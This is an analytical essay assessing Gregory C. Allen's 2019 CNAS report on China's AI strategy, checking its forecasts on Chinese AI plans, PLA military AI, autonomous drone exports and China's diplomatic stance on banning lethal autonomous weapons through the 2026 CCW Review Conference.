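# Gregory C. Allen's "Understanding China's AI Strategy" (2019) and How Its Forecasts Held Up

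## The report, its sources and the Chinese plan it analysed

In February 2019 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a report by the American analyst Gregory C. Allen on how Chinese officials, military officers and company executives thought about artificial intelligence (AI). Allen had made four trips to China in the second half of 2018. He drew on what he heard there and his reading of Chinese policy documents to make sixteen numbered judgements about China's aims, its strengths and weaknesses, and the direction of its AI and chip industries. He thought American commentary on the subject was far from the facts. Some of the report's forecasts are his own and some come from Chinese speakers he heard, and most of the forecast dates have now passed.

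Allen was then an adjunct senior fellow in CNAS's Technology and National Security Program. He had worked in corporate strategy, including at the space company Blue Origin. In September 2019 he moved to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was responsible for speeding up the US military's adoption of AI. CNAS's announcement of the move, *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (Stevens 2019), quoted a colleague who cited the China report as proof of Allen's expertise. He spent three years there and, according to his later Senate subcommittee testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, took part in government talks on AI with China and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Center for Strategic and International Studies then hired him (CSIS 2022). There he wrote two well-known reports on export controls,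 which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology abroad. According to a 2026 speaker biography, SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, he now runs his own firm, Decision Tree Research. The 2019 report therefore predates both his time in government and his public defense of the chip controls that would change the circumstances his forecasts addressed.

In Allen's reading, Chinese leaders believed that AI would shape the future balance of military and economic power, and they wanted China to lead in it and stop depending on foreign technology. They expressed concern about an AI arms race but still pursued military AI, partly because they saw a chance of "leapfrog development": overtaking a leader by skipping a stage of technology in which the leader has invested heavily. By 2018 they thought of AI as a race between two giants, China and the United States,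 though they also saw Chinese weaknesses in top researchers, technical standards, software frameworks and semiconductors. Of these weaknesses, Allen discussed semiconductors at greatest length. Advanced AI increasingly needed specially designed chips, so he expected semiconductors to become the main area of national competition outside military uses. He rated China's prospects higher in AI chips than in semiconductors generally, because a specialised chip can outperform a general-purpose one even when its maker uses an older manufacturing process. He expected China's remaining gaps to narrow, but cautioned that a financial bubble or a recession could slow the sector. He also thought commercial success mattered for security, because it made China harder to pressure and gave its military and intelligence services better technology.

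### How Allen gathered his evidence

Tsinghua University and the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs invited Allen to the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2018. In October he attended the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference also in Beijing, at the invitation of the PLA's Academy of Military Science and another Chinese institute. In November he went to a JP Morgan technology conference in Hong Kong, where Chinese AI companies presented to investors. In December he joined a fact-finding visit to Shenzhen organised by the Atlantic Council and the Swedish foreign ministry. Over the four trips he met dozens of people, including senior foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research organisations, think tank scholars and company executives.

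Allen relied on documents at least as much as on meetings. He drew on national plans, a speech on AI that President Xi Jinping gave to a Politburo study session in October 2018, white papers from government institutes, and a long survey of Chinese AI that Tsinghua University published in July 2018. He cited several of the most important texts in English translations by a small group of specialists, whom he thanked by name. They included Jeffrey Ding, Elsa Kania, Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster and Paul Triolo.

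This kind of evidence is good for showing what well-placed Chinese people were willing to tell a visiting American about AI in 2018. It is weaker on what they told one another, and weaker still on what Chinese weapons and chips could do.

Some of the most striking remarks in the report are anonymous, so a reader cannot check their wording or judge how close the speakers were to any decision. "One official" feared that AI would make states more willing to attack because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk, and "one senior PLA think tank scholar" privately favoured something like arms control for AI. Allen had promised discretion to contacts who asked for it, which is normal and probably the only way to get such meetings.

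Some of Allen's sources had reasons to influence their audiences. The World Peace Forum and the Xiangshan Forum bring foreigners to Beijing, and the hosts have an interest in the impressions visitors form. Allen quoted Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, on the need to cooperate against the dangers of AI, but added in a footnote that she "plays an important role in advancing Chinese interests before American think tank audiences". A co-founder of SenseTime, a Chinese maker of facial recognition software, was talking to potential investors when he described the company's computing power in Hong Kong. Elsa Kania, in *AI Titans, Entangled?*, a Hoover Institution paper that Allen cites, thought it difficult to judge Chinese military systems from appearance or announcements alone, and suspected that the disclosure of one classified submarine programme in English-language reporting was deliberate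 signalling.

This worry applies little or not at all to some of the sources. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu, a senior figure at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured members of China's legislature on the country's lag in technical standards, software frameworks and semiconductors. That speech was hardly meant to flatter or frighten foreigners. Executives told Allen much the same in private, and Tsinghua's survey found a serious shortage of top researchers. His account of Chinese weaknesses is therefore better supported than, for example, his account of how sincerely officials feared an arms race.

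The last difficulty is the phrase "China's leadership", which opens several of the sixteen judgements. Allen conceded at the start that the leadership is a large group with diverse views and that any generalisation about it was "essentially guaranteed to oversimplify". Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, had made the same point at more length a year earlier, describing ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments that all pursued their own interests in the name of a national strategy. Allen is not always this cautious. For example, he writes that the leadership already considered China to have reached the top international tier in AI by mid-2018, but his evidence is the Tsinghua survey, which a Tsinghua professor had presented at the World Peace Forum. The survey shows what an influential university thought, and Allen inferred that the leadership thought the same,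 which may well be true.

### The 2017 plan and its three stages

Allen's report centres on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The plan was partly a response to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Ding recounts that two professors who advised on the plan described AlphaGo's mastery of the game as a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. The plan also had economic motives. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places it in a period when Beijing wanted new sources of growth and paired generous investment in AI with very little regulation.

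The plan was less of a beginning for China's AI policy than it looked from Washington. Ding points out that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before, and that AI already ranked sixth among 69 tasks in a five-year plan for emerging industries. According to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, one of the plan's translators saw it as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot"; another interpretation was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters.

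Allen quoted from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which gives the plan's goals in three steps. Each step has a general aim and two figures, one for the "core" AI industry and a much larger one for related industries.

| By | General aim, in the translators' words | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "in step with globally advanced levels" | above 150 billion yuan | above 1 trillion yuan |
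| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | above 400 billion yuan | above 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | China as "the world's primary AI innovation center" | above 1 trillion yuan | above 10 trillion yuan |

At the exchange rate Ding used in 2018, the 2030 figures are roughly $150 billion and $1.5 trillion. The State Council also wanted initial ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, and initial AI laws and an initial capacity to assess AI security by 2025. In August 2025 the central government added goals for spreading AI through the economy, including a "penetration rate" above 90 per cent by 2030, according to Beijing Review's *China's AI blueprint* (2025).

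The plan's monetary targets are less exact than they look. Ding calculated that the 2020 goal for the core industry meant a tenfold rise in three years, but he had to use a market research firm's estimate of the industry's size in 2017 and assume that the State Council had a similar figure in mind. He also called the line between core and related industries "fuzzy". On one reading, the core covers companies whose technology could serve any industry, while smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots fall under related industries. A small change in where that line is drawn can change the core figure a great deal.

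Allen omitted the plan's monetary figures and concentrated on its ambitions. His quotations match the translation, but his framing of one goes further than the text. He wrote that the plan identifies AI as a "historic opportunity" for leapfrog technologies in national security. In the sentence he relied on, which he shortens in a footnote, the historic opportunity is the development of AI as a whole. Support for national security is one item in a list, and the leapfrogging concerns the nation's development generally. The plan does have a military side, and its drafters elsewhere call for AI to move quickly into defence innovation, but most of what they wrote concerns industry, public services and research. Ding judged economic benefit to be the primary, immediate motive behind China's AI effort.

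The drafters credited China with a world lead in speech and image recognition but acknowledged that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, and that it had too few first-rate researchers. They expected companies to choose the technology and lead in commercialising it, while the government planned, funded and regulated. Allen emphasised the role of companies. The Soviet Union had put imported chipmaking equipment to military use first and never built a competitive industry, whereas China, he argued, was using foreign technology to build companies that could sell to the world. He estimated total government spending on the plans at tens of billions of dollars, though Beijing published no total, and noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion.

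### Made in China 2025 and self-reliance

Allen paired the AIDP with an older policy, Made in China 2025, a ten-year programme for upgrading manufacturing that the State Council issued in May 2015. *Made in China 2025*, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong" and its key technologies and high-end equipment as "highly dependent on foreign countries". The programme aimed to move Chinese firms into more advanced products and increase the country's reliance on its own equipment and brands.

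The programme covers ten sectors and sets targets for domestic supply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026), Chinese firms were to meet 80 per cent of home demand for electric vehicles, mobile devices and high-performance computers, and 70 per cent for industrial robots, between 2025 and 2030. Allen gave the semiconductor goal as domestic manufacturing equal to 80 per cent of Chinese consumption by 2030. China did not yet have a separate AI policy in 2015, but when the Tsinghua researchers traced citations among Chinese policy documents, they found Made in China 2025 at the centre of the network that local governments drew on for their AI policies.

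Together, the two plans set China the goals of leading the world in AI and doing so without relying on foreigners. These goals can conflict. More than half of China's AI papers in the Tsinghua survey had foreign co-authors, and American parts, mostly chips, made up about 35 per cent of the bill of materials for each drone from DJI, the Chinese company that dominated the consumer market. Cutting those ties early would slow China's progress. Allen thought Chinese leaders meant to keep their access to foreign technology for the time being and build substitutes for the long run.

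Self-reliance became more urgent in 2018, when American export restrictions pushed ZTE, a profitable Chinese electronics manufacturer, to the edge of bankruptcy. Tan Tieniu told the legislators that China should learn its lesson about importing core components and general-purpose chips. In Senate testimony years later, Allen still said that Chinese leaders regarded the ZTE episode as a turning point. In 2019, though, he described self-reliance as a long-standing goal that had become more pressing, and the text from 2015 supports that description.

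### Three kinds of statement, and what makes one checkable

Scoring the report requires separating Allen's own forecasts from the expectations and government targets he reported. Zeng Yi, an executive at a large Chinese arms company, told the Xiangshan Forum that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, would be commonplace by 2025. Allen reported this expectation and called it consistent with Chinese weapons programmes, but he did not make the prediction himself. He was giving his own judgement when he wrote that over the next five years China would probably secure "a defensible competitive advantage across many AI application markets". The 400 billion yuan goal for 2025 is a state target. Allen never predicted that China would meet it, so a miss would not be a forecasting error on his part.

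A statement can be checked only if it has a date, a measure and clear conditions. Zeng gave a date but no measure. "Commonplace" could mean that most armies own such weapons or that soldiers regularly meet them in battle. Whether his statement proves true also depends on which machines count as autonomous, and China had taken an unusually narrow position on that question at the United Nations in 2018.

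Allen's five-year forecast runs out in early 2024. Its second half, that China would at least narrow the gap with foreign firms "in many semiconductor market segments", is easier to test than the first because market shares and generations of manufacturing technology are publicly documented. He allowed two exceptions, a major Chinese economic crisis and "some kind of major change in U.S. policy to increase competitiveness". The United States did change its policy, but largely by restricting what China could buy, and it is debatable whether that counts as a change "to increase competitiveness".

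The state targets have dates, and those for the size of the industry also have numbers, though it is unclear what counts as part of the core industry. The most ambitious target, becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre, has no number. It could be measured by research papers, patents, company revenue or the quality of a country's best models, and the 2017 plan does not specify which.

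## Intelligentized warfare and the prediction of common autonomous weapons by 2025

Allen's military argument begins with two speeches at the 2018 Xiangshan Forum. One was by Major General Ding Xiangrong, then deputy director of the general office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Speaking on 24 October, he said that China aimed to "narrow the gap" with the world's most advanced militaries by taking advantage of a revolution in information technology and "intelligent technology".

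The phrase "intelligent technology" reflects a PLA theory that war develops in stages. Chinese officers think present-day war rests on information technology (roughly, sensors, networks and guided weapons). They expect the next stage to rest on AI and call it "intelligentized" warfare (智能化). The idea predates 2018. In August 2016, five months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the Commission's Joint Operations Command Center argued in an article that the match had shown AI's "enormous potential" in combat command and decision-making. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) then used Chinese-language documents to describe the PLA's thinking at length. General Ding was stating a goal rather than making a forecast. He set no date, and by speaking of a gap he conceded that the PLA was behind.

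Zeng Yi, who spoke the next day, was much bolder. He was a senior executive at NORINCO, China's third-largest arms company by revenue and the world's ninth-largest. Besides his forecast about autonomous weapons, Zeng said that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting" and that an "AI cluster" might come to dominate a command structure that humans now dominate, according to the account CNAS published. He compared today's military machines to the body's hand and future AI systems to its brain.

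Allen was relaying other people's expectations in all of these cases. He thought the remarks about command were consistent with wider thinking in the Chinese military, but noted that Zeng did not elaborate on them. He did not mention that Zeng, as an arms executive, had an interest in persuading armies that they would soon need new weapons. In Allen's text, the year 2025 applies only to the weapons. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) later applied it to the battlefields without people, which makes Zeng's prediction sound more extravagant than it does in Allen's text.

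### The leapfrog theory and the two research centres

Zeng also said that AI would bring "leapfrog development" in military technology. The usual civilian example is the mobile phone, which spread fastest in some countries that had never built many landlines. In the military case, the United States is the country with the established technology. It leads in stealth aircraft, aircraft carriers and precision munitions, and many companies and politicians have a stake in keeping them. A Chinese think tank scholar told Allen that the United States would therefore spend too much on maintaining and upgrading mature systems and too little on new ones that could make them obsolete.

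China also has old weapons and vested interests, but Allen thought they mattered much less there. Chinese military spending had tripled in nominal yuan between 2007 and 2017, and officers generally accepted that much of their equipment needed replacing anyway. As an example, he cited China's investment in cheap, long-range uncrewed submarines, which it hoped to use to threaten American carrier groups without building equivalent fleets.

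Allen presented the theory as a Chinese belief and introduced its consequences with "if China is correct". Part of the theory may have come from the United States. For the claim about entrenched interests, he cited a complaint in *Foreign Policy* that old technology was choking the US military, and he observed that Chinese agencies routinely translate American think tank reports. If Chinese scholars are repeating American complaints, their agreement is not independent evidence that the complaints are right.

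The theory also assumes that a military can skip the old stage without missing anything it needs for the next. This was largely true of landlines but is less obviously true of armies. AI needs good sensors, secure networks, usable data and officers who know how to run joint operations, and a military acquires many of these during the stage it is supposed to skip.

As evidence of investment, Allen described two research centres in Beijing under the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The Unmanned Systems Research Center, led by Yan Ye, and the Artificial Intelligence Research Center, led by Dai Huadong, both opened in early 2018, and each had more than 100 research staff within a year. Allen considered this one of the largest and fastest-growing government AI research efforts in the world. By comparison, SenseTime had about 600 researchers, and DeepMind had about 700 employees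 in total. The AI centre did basic research with both civilian and military uses, in areas such as robotics, communication within drone swarms, and cybersecurity, and Allen thought it probably did classified work as well. He cited no document for the staff numbers, which presumably came from his meetings. They show that the PLA was hiring quickly, but not whether the research reached a combat unit.

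### The Blowfish A2

Allen's main example of a weapon already on the market was the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram helicopter drone from the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan. He himself wrote that Chinese companies were selling armed drones "with significant amounts of combat autonomy". He also wrote that Ziyan had sold the Blowfish to the United Arab Emirates and was reportedly negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan.

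Allen's evidence of the drone's autonomy was Ziyan's website, where the company advertised that it "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes". This wording could describe a drone that flies to coordinates entered by its operator and drops a bomb there, which is autonomous in an everyday sense. It could also describe a drone that chooses the target itself, as the US Defense Department's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon requires.

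Allen's source for the sales was AFP's *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* (2018). Wu, a representative at Ziyan's exhibition stand, told the news agency that the company could add an AK-47, a machine gun or "whatever the customer wants". AFP reported that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that the Saudis and Pakistanis were in discussions. This appears between two of Wu's remarks, so the information probably came from the company.

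AFP published its story on 9 November 2018, but Allen's web text dates the negotiations to "November 2019", nine months after his report came out. The February 2019 PDF from CNAS has the same mistake. Allen evidently meant 2018. An endnote on the web page also gives an impossible date, October 2019, for a Hoover Institution paper.

Later reports make it likely that Ziyan has done some business in the UAE. Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019* (2019), a trade report on the newer Blowfish A3, described a military version as "under deployment" with Emirati forces, though trade reporters often repeat what exhibitors tell them. Hannam's *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations* (2026) reports that Ziyan has since formed a ten-year partnership with a UAE firm, AxisNova Technology, to deploy and support Blowfish drones in the region. Neither report is confirmation from the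 Emirati government, and neither establishes whether the drone can choose its own targets.

The claim reached Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, who warned in a speech on 5 November 2019 (*Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*) that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. He named no manufacturer in his prepared remarks, and by saying "advertised" he avoided vouching for the technology.

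Some coverage of Esper's remark was less careful. Defense One connected it to the Blowfish A3 and ran the story under a headline about China exporting killer robots. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* (2019) described the autonomy as the companies' claim, while FlightGlobal found it unclear which drone Esper meant. Two years later, Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) credited Esper with noting that Ziyan itself advertised a fully autonomous Blowfish A3, "reportedly exported" to the Middle East. The February 2025 update of that brief no longer mentions the drone.

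Esper was probably not an independent source. He used the same Xi Jinping quotation as Allen, the same leapfrog theory, and nearly the same words about submarines and drone exports. Allen had been at the Pentagon for about two months by then. Whoever drafted the speech very likely had Allen's report, in which case the defense secretary's warning came from Allen, who had taken it from a company's website.

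### Were autonomous weapons commonplace by 2025?

Zeng's forecast can be scored in at least three ways, depending on what "commonplace" means. If it means only that armies can buy such weapons, he was right, but that was already true in 2018. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, had been on the market for years when Zeng spoke. It is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) lists China among its reported buyers. The United States also developed lethal autonomous weapons in the 1980s, according to a Pentagon advisory board, and later dropped them from its inventory. A weapon can meet the American definition without modern AI, because the test is whether an operator picks the target.

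Arms fairs are a poor guide to how common autonomous weapons are, because much of the autonomy on show doesn't involve choosing targets. In February 2025, Tollast (2025), in *Glimpse of a future robotic battlefield at Idex defence expo*, described a huge range of ground robots in Abu Dhabi, from tiny supply buggies to full-size armoured vehicles that could drive without a crew. A person may still make every decision to fire such a vehicle's weapons.

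A stricter reading requires that armies have used the weapons in war. On this reading Zeng was probably right, though hard proof is scarce. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported on the use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, in Libya, which many people took to be the first combat use of a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel had called the drone "programmed to attack targets", and the Congressional Research Service's *Emerging Military Technologies* describes it as unlikely to meet the American definition of such a weapon.

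Claims from the war in Ukraine are stronger but have similar gaps in evidence. As of February 2025, some analysts believed autonomous weapons had been used there, but US defence officials had not verified this. A year later, the International Institute for Strategic Studies' *UAVs* (2026) reported claims that a Ukrainian drone, the GOGOL-M, could identify and engage targets by itself, though confirmed technical details were still limited.

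Such claims are hard to settle because a drone that a pilot steers into a truck may differ only in software from one that picks out the truck on its own, and video of the explosion looks the same either way. Armies also have reasons to exaggerate what their weapons can do, or to keep quiet about it. Actual use could therefore be somewhat wider than the confirmed cases suggest.

Autonomous weapons are probably not used widely enough to count as a normal means of attack, which is the most natural sense of "commonplace". In an Associated Press story of 21 November 2026, which ABC News ran as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that drones able to strike independently had been used in "some select instances", but the story added that they had not been widely rolled out. Campaigners against these weapons have good reason to stress their spread,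 so their modest claim suggests that use was still limited. The same story said that the Pope and many humanitarian groups were urging action before AI weapons became "too commonplace to regulate easily", almost a year after Zeng's deadline had passed. Officials in Ukraine have said that autonomous swarms are unlikely soon because of software and hardware problems.

On its most important reading, then, Zeng's prediction did not come true by 2025, although the trend he described is real. He gave no date for battlefields without people, so that prediction cannot yet be proved wrong. Some industry professionals told Tollast that battles with few visible soldiers might already be happening, but like Zeng, they sell robots. Remotely piloted drones account for much of the killing in Ukraine, but both sides still need large numbers of drone operators and infantry.

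### How far the PLA has come

The case that the PLA is advancing fast rests mainly on what it has shown in public. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, it displayed two new uncrewed combat aircraft, apparently designed for more speed, range and payload than observers had expected. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, the parade also included at least two "loyal wingman" drones, which fly alongside crewed fighters, and an improved stealth attack drone, a type the United States does not openly operate. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) thought one new stealth drone was very likely entering mass production, because the Chinese authorities stressed that they were parading only equipment in active service.

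The Pentagon also sees progress in its latest annual report on China's military, published on 23 December 2025. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) sums up the report's theme as simultaneous disruption and progress. Pentagon analysts concluded that, despite widespread purges of senior officers and investigations across the defence industry, the PLA was still moving towards Xi's 2027 modernisation goal, which includes the ability to fight over Taiwan.

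All of this is weak evidence about AI. A parade shows that an aircraft exists, and perhaps that factories are building it, but spectators cannot tell how much it does without a human. NIDS describes one loyal wingman, the FH-97A, as a drone that crewed aircraft control remotely. Some of the evidence is also old. Congressional analysts describe China as actively pursuing swarms that could overwhelm missile defences and as developing AI tools for cyber operations, but they cite a 2017 study by Kania.

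The case that the PLA lags comes partly from Chinese experts. In *Overtaking on the Curve?* (2023), Lee found that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, judged the PLA to be far from any revolutionary use of AI. It was still struggling with the institutional reforms and basic capabilities it needed to use AI well in current operations. The title is a Chinese expression for leapfrogging a rival, and Lee's doubt about it seems justified. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick examined Chinese views of the technological obstacles to intelligentized warfare. He credited China with large investments and "apparent progress", but found it hard to tell where either the Chinese or the American military stood. American limits on chip sales also handicap the PLA.

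Both bodies of evidence come from people with something to gain. The Pentagon asks Congress for money every year, and a Chinese officer who writes about shortcomings may be asking for money too. The two cases are still compatible, because a country can build impressive uncrewed aircraft quickly while its commanders struggle to share data between services. This seems the most likely description of the PLA in 2025. But Lee's assessment is three years old and AI has improved greatly since then, so the PLA's software may have advanced further than the published studies show.

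The evidence only partly supports the leapfrog theory. The best support is the stealth attack drone, which has no acknowledged American counterpart. But if AI let China avoid the expense of matching American forces, one would expect it to lose interest in aircraft carriers. Instead, China is building both uncrewed systems and the expensive platforms it was supposed to skip. Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon's New China Report*, listed new Chinese carriers among the Pentagon report's most important revelations. The scholar who spoke to Allen about American overspending seems not to have considered that China could afford both. The theory ultimately depends on whether China is adopting military AI faster than the United States, which remains unknown.

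Zeng's "AI cluster" has the least support. Software that sorts information and suggests options to a commander would be a large change, but humans would still dominate the command structure. Lee found that the PLA was still working on the basics, which is a long way from the arrangement Zeng described. After the purges, a leadership that distrusts its generals might welcome machines that follow orders, or it might be even less willing to give up control to a system it cannot question or dismiss.

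## China's position on banning lethal autonomous weapons

Chinese officials were warning foreigners about an AI arms race while Chinese companies were exporting drones with growing autonomy. On 15 July 2018, Fu Ying told the World Peace Forum that the new technology was a "threat" to mankind and that countries should cooperate to "preemptively prevent" it. According to CNAS's published account, she also said China wanted a leading role in creating the norms. Other officials told Allen that without agreed norms, AI systems would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely. In September 2018, an influential government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, urged Beijing to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries".

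Allen thought these people could be sincere despite China's behaviour. States have often lamented an arms race while competing hard in it. The PLA scholar who privately favoured something like arms control also said it would be difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. A government that believes this can want limits and still build the weapons, because it could not tell whether its rivals were keeping to an agreement. This explains China's exports less well, since selling armed drones to Gulf states brings in money and influence but does not protect China against a rival that cheats.

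A position paper that China submitted to the United Nations in April 2018 made Allen suspicious. In his telling, the paper supported a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons but used a definition so "bizarrely narrow" that the ban would be "both unnecessary and useless", so China got good publicity without giving anything up.

### The five features

China submitted the paper to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The group decides by consensus, so any member state can block a decision.

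Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the paper's definition, which has five features. The table applies these features to a loitering munition that picks its own target but can be recalled by an operator.

| Feature | What China's definition requires | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The means to kill | Yes |
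| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful, since the operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the device once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | Killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No, if it looks for something specific, such as a radar |
| Evolution | Learning by itself and expanding its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if its software stays fixed |

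A weapon must have all five features to count, so this one falls well outside the ban. Removing the recall function would not change that, because the weapon would still look for a particular kind of target and would not learn. Under the American definition, both versions count as lethal autonomous weapons.

Allen did not explain why the ban would be unnecessary and useless, but the reasons are easy to see. The laws of war already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which rules out a weapon that kills regardless of its target. Armies also have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and whose abilities grow unexpectedly.

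The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms contains a much broader concept. Kania found that it defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to automatically pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets. A weapon that does this successfully is not indiscriminate, so China's diplomats would not have counted it as a lethal autonomous weapon.

Allen merged China's April 2018 paper with an announcement its delegation made a few days later. According to Kania, the paper did not call for a ban. China had supported a binding protocol in a December 2016 paper but left that support out of the 2018 one. Then, on 13 April, the delegation announced in Geneva that it wanted to negotiate a ban. China's position is still open to criticism because the delegation offered no broader definition of the weapons, but this sequence makes the policy look less like a single planned manoeuvre.

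Allen also left out that the delegation wanted to ban only the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons, a limit that matters at least as much as the definition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, recorded the delegation as stressing that the ban was "limited to use only". China could therefore have developed, built and stockpiled even a weapon with all five features. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

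### Why the definition was so narrow

Kania explained China's position as deliberate ambiguity. The PLA's doctrine of "legal warfare" treats international law as something to exploit against an adversary. By backing a ban in principle but keeping its terms narrow, China could side with the 26 countries that then supported one while continuing its own programmes. The United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had rejected proposals for a ban. Kania suggested that China might be trying to pressure democracies, whose voters care more about the issue.

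Another possible explanation is that Chinese officials do worry about losing control of weapons, but only in extreme cases. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE. The delegates did not consider the definition narrow, and thought that weapons with no human oversight might soon exist, especially in advanced countries like the United States. Kania herself thought the PLA was unlikely to deploy fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders value centralised control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) provides more recent support. It surveyed official, military and academic writing in China and found a real debate about ethics, with human control under the Communist Party's leadership as a central principle. It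 also found that China used ambiguity strategically, so the two explanations are compatible.

Concern about human control does not explain the definition, though. A government that mainly feared weapons without human oversight could have proposed banning them on the second feature alone. Each additional required feature exempts more of these weapons. Under China's terms, a machine that hunts people without any supervision would be exempt if it could tell one target from another.

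The definition might also have been an ordinary opening bid, but a state that opens with an extreme bid usually moves towards the others, and China has moved only a little. One reason to read it that way is that other governments were also defining autonomous weapons in ways that suited them. France and Italy argued at the 2017 talks that such weapons were purely a matter of future technology, according to *CCW Report*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. That would have kept every existing system out of the discussion.

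Deliberate ambiguity seems the best explanation, since it accounts for both the ban's limit to use and the five features in China's definition. Allen was right that the ban would have constrained almost nothing. It is less clear that this tells us much about whether the arms race warnings were sincere, since an official can be cynical about a treaty on autonomous weapons and still worry about an accidental war with the United States.

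### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China's next major paper, in December 2021, covered military AI in general. China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) presented it as China's first proposal for regulating military AI and an attempt to prevent an arms race. China urged states not to use military AI to start wars or pursue hegemony. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) pointed out that the paper did not rule out weapons that choose their own targets.

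China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) made the position more specific. It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable weapons are those with all five features from 2018. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control and comply with the laws of war, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The recallable loitering munition could qualify as acceptable.

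Many weapons fit neither category. A drone that chooses its own targets, cannot be called back and does not learn would lack at least one of the five features of an unacceptable weapon, but it would not count as acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it. China did not say what should happen to such a weapon, although it is a far more realistic danger than the machine China wanted to ban.

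The 2022 paper was still a small step forward. In 2018 China had used the five features to define lethal autonomous weapons, so weapons without them fell outside the discussion. China now accepted that other autonomous weapons also needed rules, including operator training and human involvement throughout a weapon's life, but it left each country to decide on its own measures.

China also no longer said explicitly that the prohibition should cover only use. It wrote of an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", which could also mean banning their development. But it proposed modeling the instrument on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which bans the use and transfer of those weapons but not their development or production. On research and development, China asked only for "self-restraint".

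In November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the GGE provisionally agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. This is broader than China's definition because it does not require the weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn. China could have blocked this wording and evidently did not. However, it kept its own five features as the test for a prohibition and, according to Gerald Mako in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), still held to them throughout the group's 2025 sessions.

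In October 2025 China told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It meant that states should first agree on how to define the weapons and which of them to regulate. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss these weapons, works by consensus, so China alone can keep this condition from being met. On 6 November, 156 states on the committee voted for a resolution urging the GGE to complete the elements of an instrument. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

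### The 2026 Review Conference

By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded the GGE's draft text as a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide whether to start them. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules. By the middle of that week, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

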